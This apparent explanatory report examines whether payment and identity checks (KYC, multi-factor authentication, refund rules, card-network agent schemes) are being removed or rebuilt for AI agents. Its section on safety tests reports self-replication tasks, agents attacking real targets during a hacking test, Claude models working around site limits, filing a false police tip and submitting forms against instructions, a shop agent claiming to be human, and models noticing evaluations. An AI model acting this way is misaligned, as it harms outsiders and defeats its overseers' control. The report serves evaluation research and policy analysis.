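# Payment and Identity Systems for AI Agents: Are Barriers Being Removed or Rebuilt?

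## How payments and accounts depend on a person

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes a series of actions, such as signing in to a website or buying something, without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or company it acts for, who is responsible for what it does. Agents can now book travel, shop and renew subscriptions, but the payment and account systems they use were built when the user was a person at a keyboard. Banks ask new customers to identify themselves, card issuers send prompts to phones, and websites try to block automated visitors. These are examples of friction, which means any check, cost or delay that makes it harder for an agent to pay, open an account or sign in. Safety tests of agents usually leave friction out. Since 2024, card networks, payment companies, identity providers and websites have been building ways for agents to get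 past these checks, or new controls to replace them. Whether that lowers the barriers or rebuilds them in another form depends on what the old checks did and for whom.

Anna, an invented customer in the United States, opens a bank account, registers with a travel website, buys a $380 flight there with her debit card, and asks for her money back when she sees a charge on her statement that she does not recognise. At six points, this process depends on a human being.

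### Opening the accounts

The bank first runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that regulated firms must make on their customers. The current US rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires the bank to obtain Anna's name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number before it opens the account. Within a reasonable time, the bank must also verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who she is. It can check her passport or driving licence, or it can compare her details with a credit bureau's files, in which case she doesn't have to appear in person.

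The identity check is meant to stop money launderers and terrorist financiers from banking under false names. If it fails, the bank is answerable to its regulators, even if it paid another firm to do the check, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual US bank examiners use. Anyone the account holder then defrauds bears the other losses.

The manual also covers agents in the older sense of people who act for somebody else. When an agent opens an account on another person's behalf, the bank must identify that other person, who is the customer. An AI agent could therefore fill in the form with Anna's details, and Anna would still be the bank's customer. The rule does not provide for an account whose only customer is software. When an individual opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual becomes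 the customer, and the same would presumably apply to a person who opened an account for a program. The bank carries out KYC checks when an account is opened and does not repeat them when Anna pays for a flight.

The travel website asks for much less: an email address, a password, a bot test and a ticked box. Bot detection is the set of methods a website uses to identify automated visitors and block or limit them. Some are visible, such as picture puzzles. Others run in the background and check mouse movements, typing speed or the reputation of the visitor's network address. These methods make it harder for one operator to open ten thousand accounts, guess passwords or test stolen card numbers in bulk. When they fail, the website pays for the clean-up and its customers may lose control of their accounts. Large companies also wrongly flag up to 3.3% of legitimate users, according to PYMNTS's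 *How to Prepare for Agentic Commerce Without Breaking Digital Identity* (2026), which draws on a report PYMNTS produced with Trulioo, a seller of identity checks.

Agents make the sorting harder, because a test that separates people from software will stop Anna's own agent as well as a thief's script. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* cites a figure from the fraud-prevention vendor LexisNexis Risk Solutions that agent traffic rose 450% during 2025, but without a starting level, the percentage is little help in judging how common agents are.

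Ticking the box makes a contract. The website can later point to its refund policy, and Anna has a chance to read the terms before she agrees. If they turn out badly for her, she usually bears the loss. An agent can tick the box as easily as she can, but then it is unclear what she has agreed to. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, describes the dilemma for companies that offer such agents. They can treat a purchase as authorized once it meets the most important conditions, or they can make the user review the terms every time, which is safer but makes the product less attractive.

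On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let EU consumers choose how much control to keep over contracts proposed by an AI agent. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), they would decide on first use whether to confirm every contract, none, or only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions time limits as another possible criterion. The proposal still has to pass through Parliament and Council.

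### Paying

Anna picks her flight and enters the number, expiry date and security code of her debit card. The website passes them to its payment processor, which passes them to the card network, which passes them to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is active, that the account holds enough money and that the payment does not look like fraud, then approves it within seconds. At this step the card details stand in for the cardholder, and anyone who knows them can enter them.

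Payments made without the physical card were 34.4% of US debit transactions in 2023, up from 9.6% in 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. For cards from large issuers, the same report found that merchants absorbed 49.9% of fraud losses in 2023, issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. In 2011, issuers had absorbed 59.8% and cardholders less than 1.8%. A merchant that accepts payments from agents therefore belongs to the group that already bears the largest share of these losses.

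For a purchase of this size, Anna's bank may also send a prompt to her phone, which she approves with her fingerprint. This is multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (a password), something she has (the phone) and something she is (the fingerprint). It protects against a thief who has only the card details. The European Economic Area has required a version of it since 2020. A joint report by the EU's banking authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient of the payment was outside the area, where the law does not require the extra step and merchants often skip it. Payments across that border also differ in other ways, so the extra step cannot explain the whole gap.

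The prompt offers less protection when a payer approves the wrong payment. Users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the area in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the transfers themselves. An approval on a phone shows that someone with the phone accepted the payment, but not that they understood what they were paying for. Once a payer has approved a payment, they tend to bear the loss.

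### Getting the money back

Suppose a thief has copied Anna's card and she spots the charge on her next statement. Her claim rests on Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains how the rule limits a customer's losses after a card or code is lost or stolen. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft, she owes at most $50. If she reports later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement with the first unauthorized charge, she owes at most $500. There is no limit on what she owes for transfers after those 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented.

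In one of Benton's examples, a customer learns on Monday that her card is gone. A thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, for a total of $500. Carelessness does not increase what she owes, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. US lawmakers deliberately put this risk on financial institutions because they foresaw that thieves would steal cards and other access devices, according to Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*.

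The refund claim, the last of the six checks, depends most on a person. Someone has to read the statement, know which purchases she made, and complain in time.

### Why KYC and multi-factor authentication fit agents badly

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note published in April, examines this mismatch. Its views are not necessarily the Fund's. Davidovic and Tourpe write that under most payment regimes, each payment order should be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or someone the law recognises as the account holder's agent. A person who clicks "buy" gives the instruction and makes the payment in one act. An AI agent instead works from an objective, such as the note's example of buying the latest book on a topic, whenever it appears on any platform, at the best price. If the agent also completes the purchase,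 nobody has approved that particular transaction. Davidovic and Tourpe describe this as a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

The objective does not determine what the agent will do, either. Language models sample their outputs from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different purchases, and they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. Payment systems run on fixed rules and require the same result every time. KYC and multi-factor authentication assume a human user who explicitly approves. When an agent acts for the user, a bank would need to establish which agent is acting and what the user wanted, and neither check provides that information. Fraud models have a related weakness because they learn the spending patterns of people.

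Davidovic and Tourpe propose keeping the two kinds of system apart by using three layers. In the first, the AI model searches, compares and proposes a payment. The second applies fixed rules, such as a spending limit or a sanctions list, and accepts or rejects the proposal. The third moves the money and does no reasoning. They would add human approval for large or risky payments, though they note that waiting for a person can disrupt the timing of payments between institutions.

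The note is a conceptual paper that did not test agents against a bank's checks, and it presents the layers as a design principle, not as a description of how payment systems work today. Its case is also stronger for multi-factor authentication than for KYC. If an agent must wait for Anna's fingerprint, she is back to approving each purchase and has gained little. If she gives it a way to answer the prompt without her, the prompt no longer shows that she is there. KYC avoids this problem because Anna remains the customer whoever does the shopping, but it does not record which software is spending her money. Proposed Know Your Agent (KYA) checks would fill that gap by checking which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) covers a speech in which a president at the Chinese fintech Ant Group called KYA the next compliance challenge for financial firms.

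### Keys, signatures and tokens

Most of the new systems rely on a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and may give the public key to anyone. Anna's phone might hold a private key in a protected chip, while her bank has the matching public key on file. The phone uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, and the bank uses the public key to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message hasn't changed. If the phone signs "one flight to Lisbon, at most $400" and somebody changes 400 to 4,000, the check fails. The bank can tell from a valid signature that someone used Anna's key, but not whether it was Anna.

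Signatures also make verifiable credentials and mandates possible. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about someone that others can check without asking the issuer each time. For example, a licensing office can sign a statement that Anna is over 18, and a wine shop can check the signature itself. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. The Lisbon message would be a simple mandate.

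A payment token stands in for a card number and works only under set conditions. Anna's bank could issue one that works only at the travel website, so a thief who copied it could not use it elsewhere. Davidovic and Tourpe mention tokens from the payment company Stripe that let an agent pay with a user-approved method without seeing the card details.

A delegated credential does for accounts roughly what a payment token does for cards. It is a key or token that lets an agent take limited actions in its principal's name, and the principal can revoke it. For example, Anna could let her agent read her calendar to find a free weekend without letting it delete anything or learn her password. OAuth 2.0, an established web standard, already works roughly this way.

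A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. It moves on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Someone can pay a seller about five dollars by sending five one-dollar tokens, without a card or a bank's approval. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that stablecoins have at times slipped from their fixed value. For agents, it matters more that software needs only a wallet's private key to control the stablecoins in it.

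### Whose payment is it?

Suppose Anna lets an agent book the flight. If it buys a ticket that fits what she asked for, it has acted within its instructions, and the checks have nothing to catch. But instructions don't cover everything. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every preference the user stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition and that she never authorized this one.

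The problem is worse when an agent holds real credentials but exceeds its instructions. Anna set a limit of $400 and the agent spends $900. Her bank account and card are genuine and she gave the agent the number, so every check before the refund claim passes, but none tests whether the agent stayed within her limit. For debit cards, the refund claim fails too. The definition of an unauthorized transfer in eCFR excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until she tells the bank that this person's authority has ended. The official interpretation in the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and makes the consumer fully liable, so the $50 and $500 ceilings on liability don't apply.

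Credit cards give users more room to dispute a purchase. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats use of a card as unauthorized only if the person using it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An agent with Anna's card arguably has apparent authority, since it looks to the shop as though she sent it. But she may also dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects disappointed users to stretch this right, and merchants to bear the loss in practice. Businesses have less protection, because a payment order generally binds a company, even if nobody there authorized it, when the bank follows the security procedure they agreed on.

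Goodwin considers the law between a user and her bank largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members are US retail banks, finds it uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to agent payments, and Davidovic and Tourpe think that current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorized use from a user's negligence when an agent misdirects funds. The text of the debit rule supports Goodwin's view, because Anna bears the loss however the agent is classified. If it is merely her tool, she made the transfer herself, and if it counts as somebody to whom she gave the card, the exclusion applies. As Goodwin says, it is still unclear whether she can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The proposed EU act leaves the same kind of loss to 27 national legal systems. According to William Fry, the act's ban on manipulative design also does not specifically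 address merchants who manipulate the agent itself, for instance through instructions hidden on a product page.

In the remaining situation, the agent has no consenting person behind it. A criminal may run it on Anna's stolen card details, or it may act for nobody. With a stolen card, the older protections work much as they did before agents existed. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, a bankers' association's summary of official guidance, counts a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the card or code through fraud, so Anna has her claim. If the agent spends stablecoins from a wallet it controls, there may be no cardholder to notice a charge and no bank to receive a complaint, so only checks made beforehand could stop the payment.

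When a company opens its system to agents, it can drop an old check, rely on a person having passed it in advance, or replace it with an agent-specific control. A seller drops the check when it takes stablecoins from any wallet without asking for a name or an account. Anna passed a check in advance when she completed KYC to open her bank account, perhaps years before any agent spent from it. An agent-specific control is a check designed for agents, such as a spending cap, a registration or a signed permission. The check Anna passed keeps out an agent with no access to her accounts or anyone else's, but it doesn't stop an agent that has her card from overspending. An agent-specific control can limit overspending. If her bank enforces a cap of $400, the agent cannot buy the $900 ticket, but it can still buy the one-hour connection for $380, and a thief who takes over the agent can still spend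 up to the cap.

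## What safety tests of agents leave out

Researchers usually test what an agent could do without a consenting person behind it by building a simulated bank, website or cloud company rather than using a real one. The agent's score then depends both on its abilities and on how closely the simulation resembles the real service.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows the problem well. The institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI models since November 2023. One danger it tracks is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. An agent that tried this would need money and rented computing power, so it would have to deal with the same banks and cloud companies as any other customer.

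### The self-replication tasks

The institute's test suite, RepliBench, splits self-replication into separate skills. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the KYC checks that financial services require. The published trend uses 11 of the suite's 20 tasks. These 11 cover four steps: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. The institute normally ran each task ten times per model and averaged the success rates.

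The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The five top-scoring models struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, the steps where a company outside the test would check who they were.

The AI Security Institute warns that the tasks simplify real actions and that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting. It judged the models of the time unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. Its companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

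A real attempt would also require an agent to complete several steps in a row undetected. If, to use invented numbers, an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it will complete all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. If it must also pass a real identity check, and does so one time in ten, its success rate drops to 1.3%. Over a hundred attempts, it would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73), but a real bank would probably notice the repeated applications long before the hundredth. Much of the protection comes from what happens after a failed attempt, which a simulated check can easily leave out.

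The institute's newer results concern hacking. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview was also the first to complete both of the institute's simulated target networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. The 60% from summer 2025 therefore probably understates what current agents would score on the same tasks. But the hacking results have a similar gap: the institute says they do not show how models would perform against company systems that somebody is defending.

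### Why testers use stand-ins

Safety tests leave some things out for legal reasons. To find out whether an agent can pass a bank's KYC check with no person behind it, a tester would have to submit a real application in the name of someone who does not exist or has not consented. Giving a bank false identity details can be a crime in the United States, whatever the purpose. Tests that reach other people's systems can also lead to lawsuits. A nonprofit sued OpenAI after the company's agents got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

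Harm to outsiders is another concern, and the AI Security Institute has caused some itself. It gave agents internet access during a hacking test to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. On 1 October, it announced that most testing could resume (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

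Stand-ins are also cheaper and easier to repeat. Eleven tasks at ten runs each come to 110 attempts per model. If each attempt at a real bank or cloud company meant a new application, a deposit or a bill, the cost would mount quickly. The companies' bot detection might recognise the laboratory after the first few attempts, and the later results would then not be comparable with the earlier ones. Real companies also change their checks without notice. If the tasks had used a live bank that tightened its checks between 2023 and 2025, a better model might have scored lower than a worse one. Because the tasks are fixed, the institute can attribute the rise from 5% to 60% to the models, but the score cannot reflect changes in the checks that agents face outside the test.

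### Anthropic's tests on the live web

Some tests do use real websites. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on such sites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour was persistence, in which a model worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

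In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The form did not require a name, so the agent met no identity check. The tip ended up as spam and never reached homicide investigators, but The Pulse of NH notes that officials did not explain why, so bot detection may not have been the reason.

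Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October.

Two other cases are closer to the problem of an agent exceeding its instructions. Researchers told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model filed a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A person might have noticed the difference between practicing and filing, but neither website could check which was intended.

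The report also covers two cases in which a model obtained public data without paying the fee that government bodies charge for it. The fee was a weak barrier in those cases, so a simulated system that reliably refused access until the agent paid would have been stricter than the real one.

Anthropic responded by extending its suspension of live internet access from some high-risk and hacking tests to all its internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

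OpenAI has moved the same way. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company now trains its leading models on an "offline world" of stored web pages and considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations that run higher-risk hacking tests to limit agents' permissions and give agents short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly.

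These precautions are sensible, but they take tests further from the checks that deployed agents meet. A stored copy of a checkout page can show an agent where to type the card number, but it isn't connected to a bank that could refuse the card. Customers' agents still use the live web. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

### A shop with real customers

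Trials with real money avoid part of this problem. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

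Willison's *Project Vend* describes an agent that Anthropic and Andon Labs told to buy stock from wholesalers and sell it at a profit. They gave it a cash balance, and its instructions said that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It could also search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office chat system and set prices. Because people had already set up the balance and a checkout, the agent could trade without first persuading a bank to take it as a customer.

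Anthropic's follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked Claudius, the AI agent running the company's shop, into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that Claudius claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* mentions that it also made up an address on the payment app Venmo for customers to pay into. In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "CEO" to set business goals and approve strategies, and the shop became profitable, according to the technology site The Decoder.

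A KYC check or a fingerprint prompt would not have prevented the discounts, because the agent was allowed to set prices and set them too low. Spending caps would not have helped much either, since it lost the money on sales. Project Vend therefore provides some evidence about an agent's judgement once people have given it money and a way to trade, but almost none about whether it could have obtained them alone. The self-replication tasks mostly test whether an agent can obtain resources, but against simplified checks.

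### Too easy and too hard

A simulated test is easier than the real task when its checks are weaker. Its identity check may accept documents that a bank would reject, and no fraud team reviews the account a week later. The AI Security Institute also says that delays, costs and the difficulty of connecting systems may make agents perform worse in the real world than in tests. It withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so its report does not show how large the gap is for any particular check.

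The same test can be harder than real use because the agent lacks tools that deployed agents have. Anna can give her agent a payment token, while an agent in the test must get money without being given any. The institute found signs that such tools were spreading. It examined more than 1,000 public connectors for finance, pieces of software that let AI models use outside services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let agents carry out actions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. The institute did not check whether the connectors worked as their publishers claimed, so this is better evidence that the tools are available than that agents are using them.

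Improving the software around a model, including its tools and instructions, can raise its scores without any change to the model itself. In one of the institute's hacking tests, two weeks of this work raised a model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. Test rules can also restrict what an agent does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks the action and ends the task when a model aggressively probes the edge of its test environment, whereas an agent outside the test might continue.

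Stand-ins may also change how a model behaves. The institute searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for models that deliberately underperformed. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. An unconvincing stand-in for a bank could prompt the same reaction, and it is hard to predict whether the agent would then look safer or more dangerous.

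The net effect of these errors depends on what people have given the agent. If a user has given it a card and it overspends, a test in which it starts with no money and no card probably makes the harm look harder to cause than it is. If nobody has given it anything, weak simulated checks probably make the harm look easier to cause than it is.

### Does friction make the risk low?

A sceptic could argue that high test scores are little cause for worry, because an agent that passes a simulated KYC check has not opened a real account. On this view, real checks would stop an agent with no person behind it before it could do serious damage. The institute's own judgement that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions gives this argument some support. So does one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, described in Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize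 Real-World Harm*. An agent that had reached the live internet tried and failed to pay for a phone number, although the failure did not end its attempt.

The argument works only if the agent has to pass the check itself and has no easier route. A criminal with a verified account can pass the check for the agent, and strict checks at a bank don't stop an agent that can operate without one.

Friction also changes over time, so the sceptic's conclusion may have been right about banks and cloud companies in summer 2025 but no longer hold in 2026, even if the models had not improved. Services such as Stripe Projects now let agents open cloud accounts. A 2025 test that gave an agent no way to do this would now leave out an option that the agent's users have.

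This reply does not show that the risk is rising, because a new route can come with new checks. If a cloud company opens an account for an agent only when a verified person has linked a card and set a spending limit, Anna's agent can get an account more easily than before, but an agent without such a person may find it no easier. If the company accepts any wallet that can pay, both agents can get accounts. An agent's score on the institute's tasks would be the same in either case.

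## Visa and Mastercard: card payments by registered agents

Since 2025, Visa and Mastercard have each built ways for an agent to pay with its principal's card without seeing the card number. Anna still passes the KYC check at her bank herself. Later, at the travel website, a register of approved agents, signed web requests and payment tokens with limits replace the bot test, the typed card details and the prompt on her phone.

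### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay on 29 April, promising that shops and banks would be able to recognise purchases made by agents. An agent must register with Mastercard and be certified before it can pay for anyone. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a technical guide for merchants, sets out the conditions. The agent must confirm who the user is, get explicit authorization, and pay with tokens, never handling card numbers. It must also record and pass on exactly what the user asked for, including quantities and constraints, and follow privacy rules. The conditions do not cover how well the agent shops.

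Mastercard continues to monitor agents after admitting them. In a June 2026 interview with Business Standard, *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, Mastercard's Matthew Driver says the company tracks 18 or 19 variables, including changes in an agent's behaviour over time and the number of disputes it causes. An agent that breaks the performance rules faces a review and possibly penalties.

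The second step is the cardholder's consent. Anna signs in to the company that runs her agent, proves that the card is hers and authorizes the agent to buy. For this, the leading agent companies use a payment passkey, a private key on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face.

The agent company then asks the network for a payment token. According to Mastercard's guide, a token can be limited to a single purchase, one merchant, a maximum amount or a set period. Eco, a stablecoin company that has published explanations of Agent Pay, describes the token as bound to the cardholder's rules, so the network can check those rules whenever somebody tries to use the token. Eco also describes a field that identifies the agent, which lets a bank see which software made a purchase as well as whose card paid for it.

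At checkout, the agent enters the token in the ordinary card fields. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) presents this as a way for shops to accept agents without writing new code. The agent is not allowed to use a card Anna has saved on the website, even if it is logged in as her, because her bank could not then tell that an agent was paying.

Finally, the shop's payment processor sends the token to Mastercard, which exchanges it for the real card details and forwards the request to Anna's bank. The bank runs its usual checks, but now also knows that an agent is involved, and it can still refuse the payment.

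This sequence often omits the prompt on Anna's phone. Shops trigger such prompts through 3-D Secure, a system that lets the card's issuer ask the cardholder to confirm their identity during an online purchase. An agent usually fails this check because it cannot respond for her, so Mastercard advises merchants to skip it for certified agents and not to treat the missing authentication as a sign of fraud. The agent company has to establish that Anna consented, and it may do so well before the purchase. For scheduled or delayed purchases, Mastercard requires the cardholder's verification in advance. If Anna tells her agent on Monday to book once the fare drops below $400, and it drops on Thursday, she will have given her fingerprint three days before the payment.

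A newer version of 3-D Secure, now rolling out, lets a bank ask Anna to approve a purchase in the bank's app while the agent waits. This would bring back both the check on each purchase and the interruption to Anna.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

An agent must reach the checkout before it can pay, and many shops try to keep software out. Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, writes in *From bot to buyer* that agents' purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems were designed to block. To address this, Visa worked with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, to develop the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa released in October 2025. The protocol lets an agent show a shop that Visa has approved it and that it has come to look at or buy a product. The agent can also pass on whether the customer already has an account there and how they will pay.

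Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how the signatures work. Whenever a browser or agent opens a web page, it sends the website a short message, called a request, that names the site and the page. A registered agent adds two lines to this message. One lists which parts of the request the agent has signed and gives several details:

- the identifier of the agent's key
- the times at which the signature was created and expires
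- a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once
- a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying

The other line contains the signature, which the agent computes with its private key. Mastercard's system uses the same method, which builds on a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth.

When Anna's agent asks for the travel website's checkout page, Cloudflare can check the request on the website's behalf. It first confirms that both lines are present, then looks up the key's identifier in a public directory that Visa hosts for its registered agents and fetches the matching public key. It checks that the signature has not expired, that nobody has recently used the same nonce and that the tag is a permitted one. It then rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed from the request, and uses the public key to test the signature against that text. A merchant can also run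 these checks itself, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* includes sample code for them.

The times and the nonce protect against replay, in which a thief copies a genuine request and sends it again. Mastercard tells merchants to reject signatures with a lifetime of more than eight minutes and to store each nonce for that long. If the agent signs a request at noon and a thief resends it at 12:03, the signature is still valid, but the merchant has already seen the nonce and blocks the copy. By 12:09 the signature has expired. Changing the nonce or the expiry time makes the signature invalid. The copy also fails at any other shop, because the agent signed the first shop's web address.

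Merchants still have to implement these rules correctly, and the examples in Mastercard's guide could lead to mistakes. The sample request is valid for an hour, so the eight-minute rule would block it. The sample code accepts Visa's two tags but not Mastercard's own, so a merchant who copied it unchanged would reject Mastercard's agents.

In the sample requests from both Cloudflare and Mastercard, the signature covers the website's address and the page requested, but not a price or product. It shows that a registered agent asked for the checkout page. A merchant needs more signed data to learn who the customer is and how they will pay, and Visa's protocol has separate signatures for that data.

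### One flight, three ways to go wrong

Suppose Anna asks her agent for a flight to Lisbon for at most $400, from the travel website only, by Friday night. If she has a Mastercard, she confirms the instruction with her fingerprint and the agent company obtains a token with those three limits. The agent signs its requests, so the website lets it in. It finds a flight for $380 and enters the token. Mastercard checks the limits and passes the request to her bank, which approves it.

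A purchase with a Visa card works in much the same way, except that the website looks up the agent's key in Visa's directory, and at the checkout the agent changes its tag from browsing to paying. The token comes from Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's wider programme for agent payments.

If the agent tries to buy a $900 ticket with the token, the network can compare the amount with Anna's limit and refuse the payment. Her ordinary debit card lacked this protection. It only works if somebody has set a suitable limit, and Mastercard's guide describes limits as optional. If the $400 limit applies to each purchase and not to the total, the agent can buy two $380 tickets unless the token works only once. Visa (2026) lists spend controls among the features of Intelligent Commerce Connect, a service for businesses that it announced in April, but doesn't explain how they work.

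Some merchants can also refuse the purchase themselves. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* divides merchants into three levels by how closely their systems connect to agents. Merchants at the top level register the customer's instructions and are supposed to test that their systems reject requests that fall outside those instructions. At the basic level, the travel website receives what looks like an ordinary card number and has no instructions to compare the purchase with.

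A stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. A thief can't use Anna's at an electronics shop, for more than $400 or after Friday. If it works only once, it is useless as soon as the agent has booked. But a thief who controls the agent also controls its unused tokens, and could book a $380 flight for somebody else. Anna should then have the same refund claim as for a stolen card, if she notices the charge. Mastercard therefore overstates the protection when it tells merchants that even a compromised agent yields no usable payment data, which is true only of the card number. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* adds that an agent that criminals have taken over, with its credentials intact, will pass every identity check. DataDome sells bot detection, including software that monitors verified agents for changes in behaviour, but the point follows from how signatures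 work.

The limits do not prevent an agent from buying the wrong item, such as the $380 flight with the one-hour connection, which satisfies all three. A benchmark that Visa published in November 2026 suggests that such mistakes could be common. It gave 22 AI models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television. The models had to ask what the customer needed, and buy nothing if no product was suitable. They failed 42.8% of the 990 attempts, and 54% of the failed attempts still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all attempts, or roughly 230, therefore ended in a purchase that the model should not have made or could not justify.

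The share of wrong products was probably lower than 23%, because a model also failed if it chose a product without finding out everything the customer wanted. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst 28.9%. The benchmark tests whether a model learns what the customer wants and chooses the right product, which neither the token nor the signature checks. It does not yet cover checkout or payment.

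If the agent makes a wrong purchase, Anna has to dispute the charge. Mastercard's usual dispute rules apply to agents' purchases, and Fourez expects the data sent with an order, such as the basket and the spending limit, to help settle disputes. That data can show that the agent stayed within her $400 limit, but not that Anna would have refused a one-hour connection if the agent had asked her. Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the user's instructions that Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to provide better evidence. American Express comes closer to offering a remedy because, according to Mastercard's guide, its programme covers cardholders for losses caused by registered agents' errors. This spares the customer the loss but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

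### Many enabled cards, few purchases

In September 2025 Mastercard (2025) said it would enable all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by that year's holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. Enabling a card lets an agent get a token for it, but the cardholder may never use an agent or even know that the option exists. Mastercard has since reported live purchases in Thailand and Latin America, and its merchant guide describes certified agents' payments as running in production, but it gives no total. Mastercard has also added Agent Pay for Machines, which is designed for very small payments between programs.

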